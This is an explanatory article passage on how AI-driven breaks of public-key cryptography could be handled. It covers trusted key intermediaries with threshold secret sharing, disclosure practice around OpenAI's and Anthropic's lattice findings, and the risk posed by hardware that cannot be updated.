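Backup algorithms would not help if every form of public-key encryption turned out to be breakable, as in Impagliazzo's hypothetical world Minicrypt. AI could have the same effect in practice if it broke individual algorithms faster than people could replace them. People could still encrypt files with AES and check that a software update was genuine, but they could not agree on a secret key with a stranger online.

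Friends could exchange a key in person, for example by scanning a code on each other's phones. That wouldn't work for websites, because nobody can visit every shop and bank before going online. AI Frontiers suggests using a trusted intermediary instead. A visit to the bank might then work like this:

1. The customer gets a card, like the SIM card in a phone, which holds a secret key that she shares with the intermediary. The bank shares a different key with it.
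2. She asks the intermediary for a connection to the bank.
3. The intermediary makes a new random key. It encrypts one copy with her key and another with the bank's, and sends them out.
4. She and the bank decrypt their copies and use the new key for AES.

She would probably notice little difference, but the intermediary would know the key to every conversation. It could read them all, or pretend to be the bank. A government could order it to hand over the keys or to cut someone off. In the 1990s the US government proposed something similar, the Clipper chip, which would have encrypted phone calls while the government held the keys. The chip failed partly because people could use public-key encryption instead, which they couldn't do if that encryption were broken.

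AI Frontiers proposes using Shamir-style secret sharing to split key-making among five providers in different countries, so that at least three would have to cooperate to make a key. No single court order or break-in would be enough to read people's messages. This is still weaker than today's encrypted messaging, where users don't have to trust any provider. AI Frontiers also recommends agreeing on the design now, because a system built in an emergency would probably have fewer privacy protections.

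### Who should be told, and when

Researchers who find a flaw in a program usually tell its maker privately, wait for a fix and then publish. Anthropic did much the same with HAWK, which nobody was using. This is harder with a widely used algorithm. A software company can often fix a flaw in weeks, but replacing RSA takes years, and no company can count on keeping a discovery secret for that long. OpenAI and Anthropic separately found weaknesses, so a third laboratory could well find them too.

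Publishing everything at once would let experts check the result and give everyone the same warning, but it would also give criminals the method while most systems were still vulnerable. In December the companies told the public that there was a problem, but discussed the details privately with the government and briefed some outsiders, such as Prince. Even this partial disclosure alerts rivals that there is something to find. An organisation that doesn't know which algorithm is weak also can't tell which of its systems to repair first.

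Google tried another approach in spring 2026, after improving the quantum attack on elliptic curves. Help Net Security's *Cloudflare moves up its post-quantum deadline* (2026) reports that Google kept the algorithm secret but published a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a claim is true without revealing anything else. OpenAI and Anthropic could perhaps do the same, which would let outsiders judge how serious the weaknesses are.

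Anthropic's handling of the lattice papers drew much more criticism. CNN's *Inside the ‘horrible game of telephone’ that set off panic* describes how an employee posted the 283-page main paper in the chat channel of a cryptography workshop on 15 November and asked the members to share it only with close collaborators. Rumours spread for two weeks. One person who said he had been briefed posted a hash of the paper's title, and by the next morning someone had worked out the title from the hash. Meanwhile, companies paid consultants to prepare for a break of RSA, although the paper did not contain one.

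Toby Murray of the University of Melbourne saw "little reason to keep it secret for so long", because the result had no immediate implications for security. Kobeissi asked why it had been left to people like him to reassure the public. Ciaran Martin, formerly of the NCSC, called the AI companies' silence "a clown show", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* (2026).

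Anthropic had good reason to let experts read the paper first, since earlier claims of quantum attacks on lattices had proved flawed, but it could have done so without staying silent. A short notice in mid-November that it had a theoretical result with no effect on keys in use would have prevented most of the panic. Eurasia Review's *When AI Makes News Faster Than Science Can Explain It* (2026) suggests brief, dated statements of what is known, what is confidential and what people need to do. Its model is how the European Space Agency reported the risk from asteroid 2024 YR4. The agency published an estimated 2.8% chance of impact and revised it to 0.001% a week later.

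Another option is to stop using AI to look for weaknesses in encryption. On 30 November The Information reported that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, had told staff to stop giving the company's models cryptography problems, because a breakthrough could "melt the internet". Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Restricts AI Research Into Breaking Encryption* explains that this was a restriction rather than a complete halt, and that OpenAI had not confirmed it. Five days later OpenAI and Anthropic defended continued testing, arguing that adversaries will make similar discoveries anyway. The two positions are compatible if OpenAI has limited the work to a small group. That would reduce the number of people who could leak or steal an attack, but also the number looking for weaknesses to fix.

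Governments may have their own reasons to keep such discoveries secret. AI Frontiers warns that intelligence agencies have tended to do so, and that an AI company might have to do the same. The NSA has a conflict of interest, because it both protects American systems and reads foreign messages. In this case it urged people to adopt stronger encryption, which will make its own spying harder. Outsiders cannot know whether it is keeping anything else secret.

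### New designs and old machines

Optimists expect AI to make the next generation of cryptography stronger. Mythos Preview found the weakness in HAWK before anyone depended on the scheme, and standards bodies could test every future candidate the same way. AI can also help organisations replace old algorithms by finding where they are used, writing the new code and proving that the code is correct. Past replacements took 10 to 20 years, and most of the work was human labour, so AI might make the process much faster. A design that survives attacks by today's AI could still fail against a better AI, but it would have passed a harder test than RSA had when people adopted it.

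Pessimists point to devices that are hard to update. Many devices run new software only if it carries the maker's signature, and some check that signature with an algorithm and public key fixed in the hardware. If an attacker could forge the signature, the device would accept malicious software as genuine. The maker couldn't safely correct this with an update, because the device couldn't reliably distinguish the maker's update from the attacker's.

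The NSA warned that buying such equipment now could create "persistent vulnerabilities" and require costly replacements, according to The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026). The agency also advises isolating and monitoring systems that can't be fixed immediately. Unless someone replaces it early, a factory controller installed in 2026 and meant to last 20 years will still be in use in 2046, eleven years after the last government deadline.
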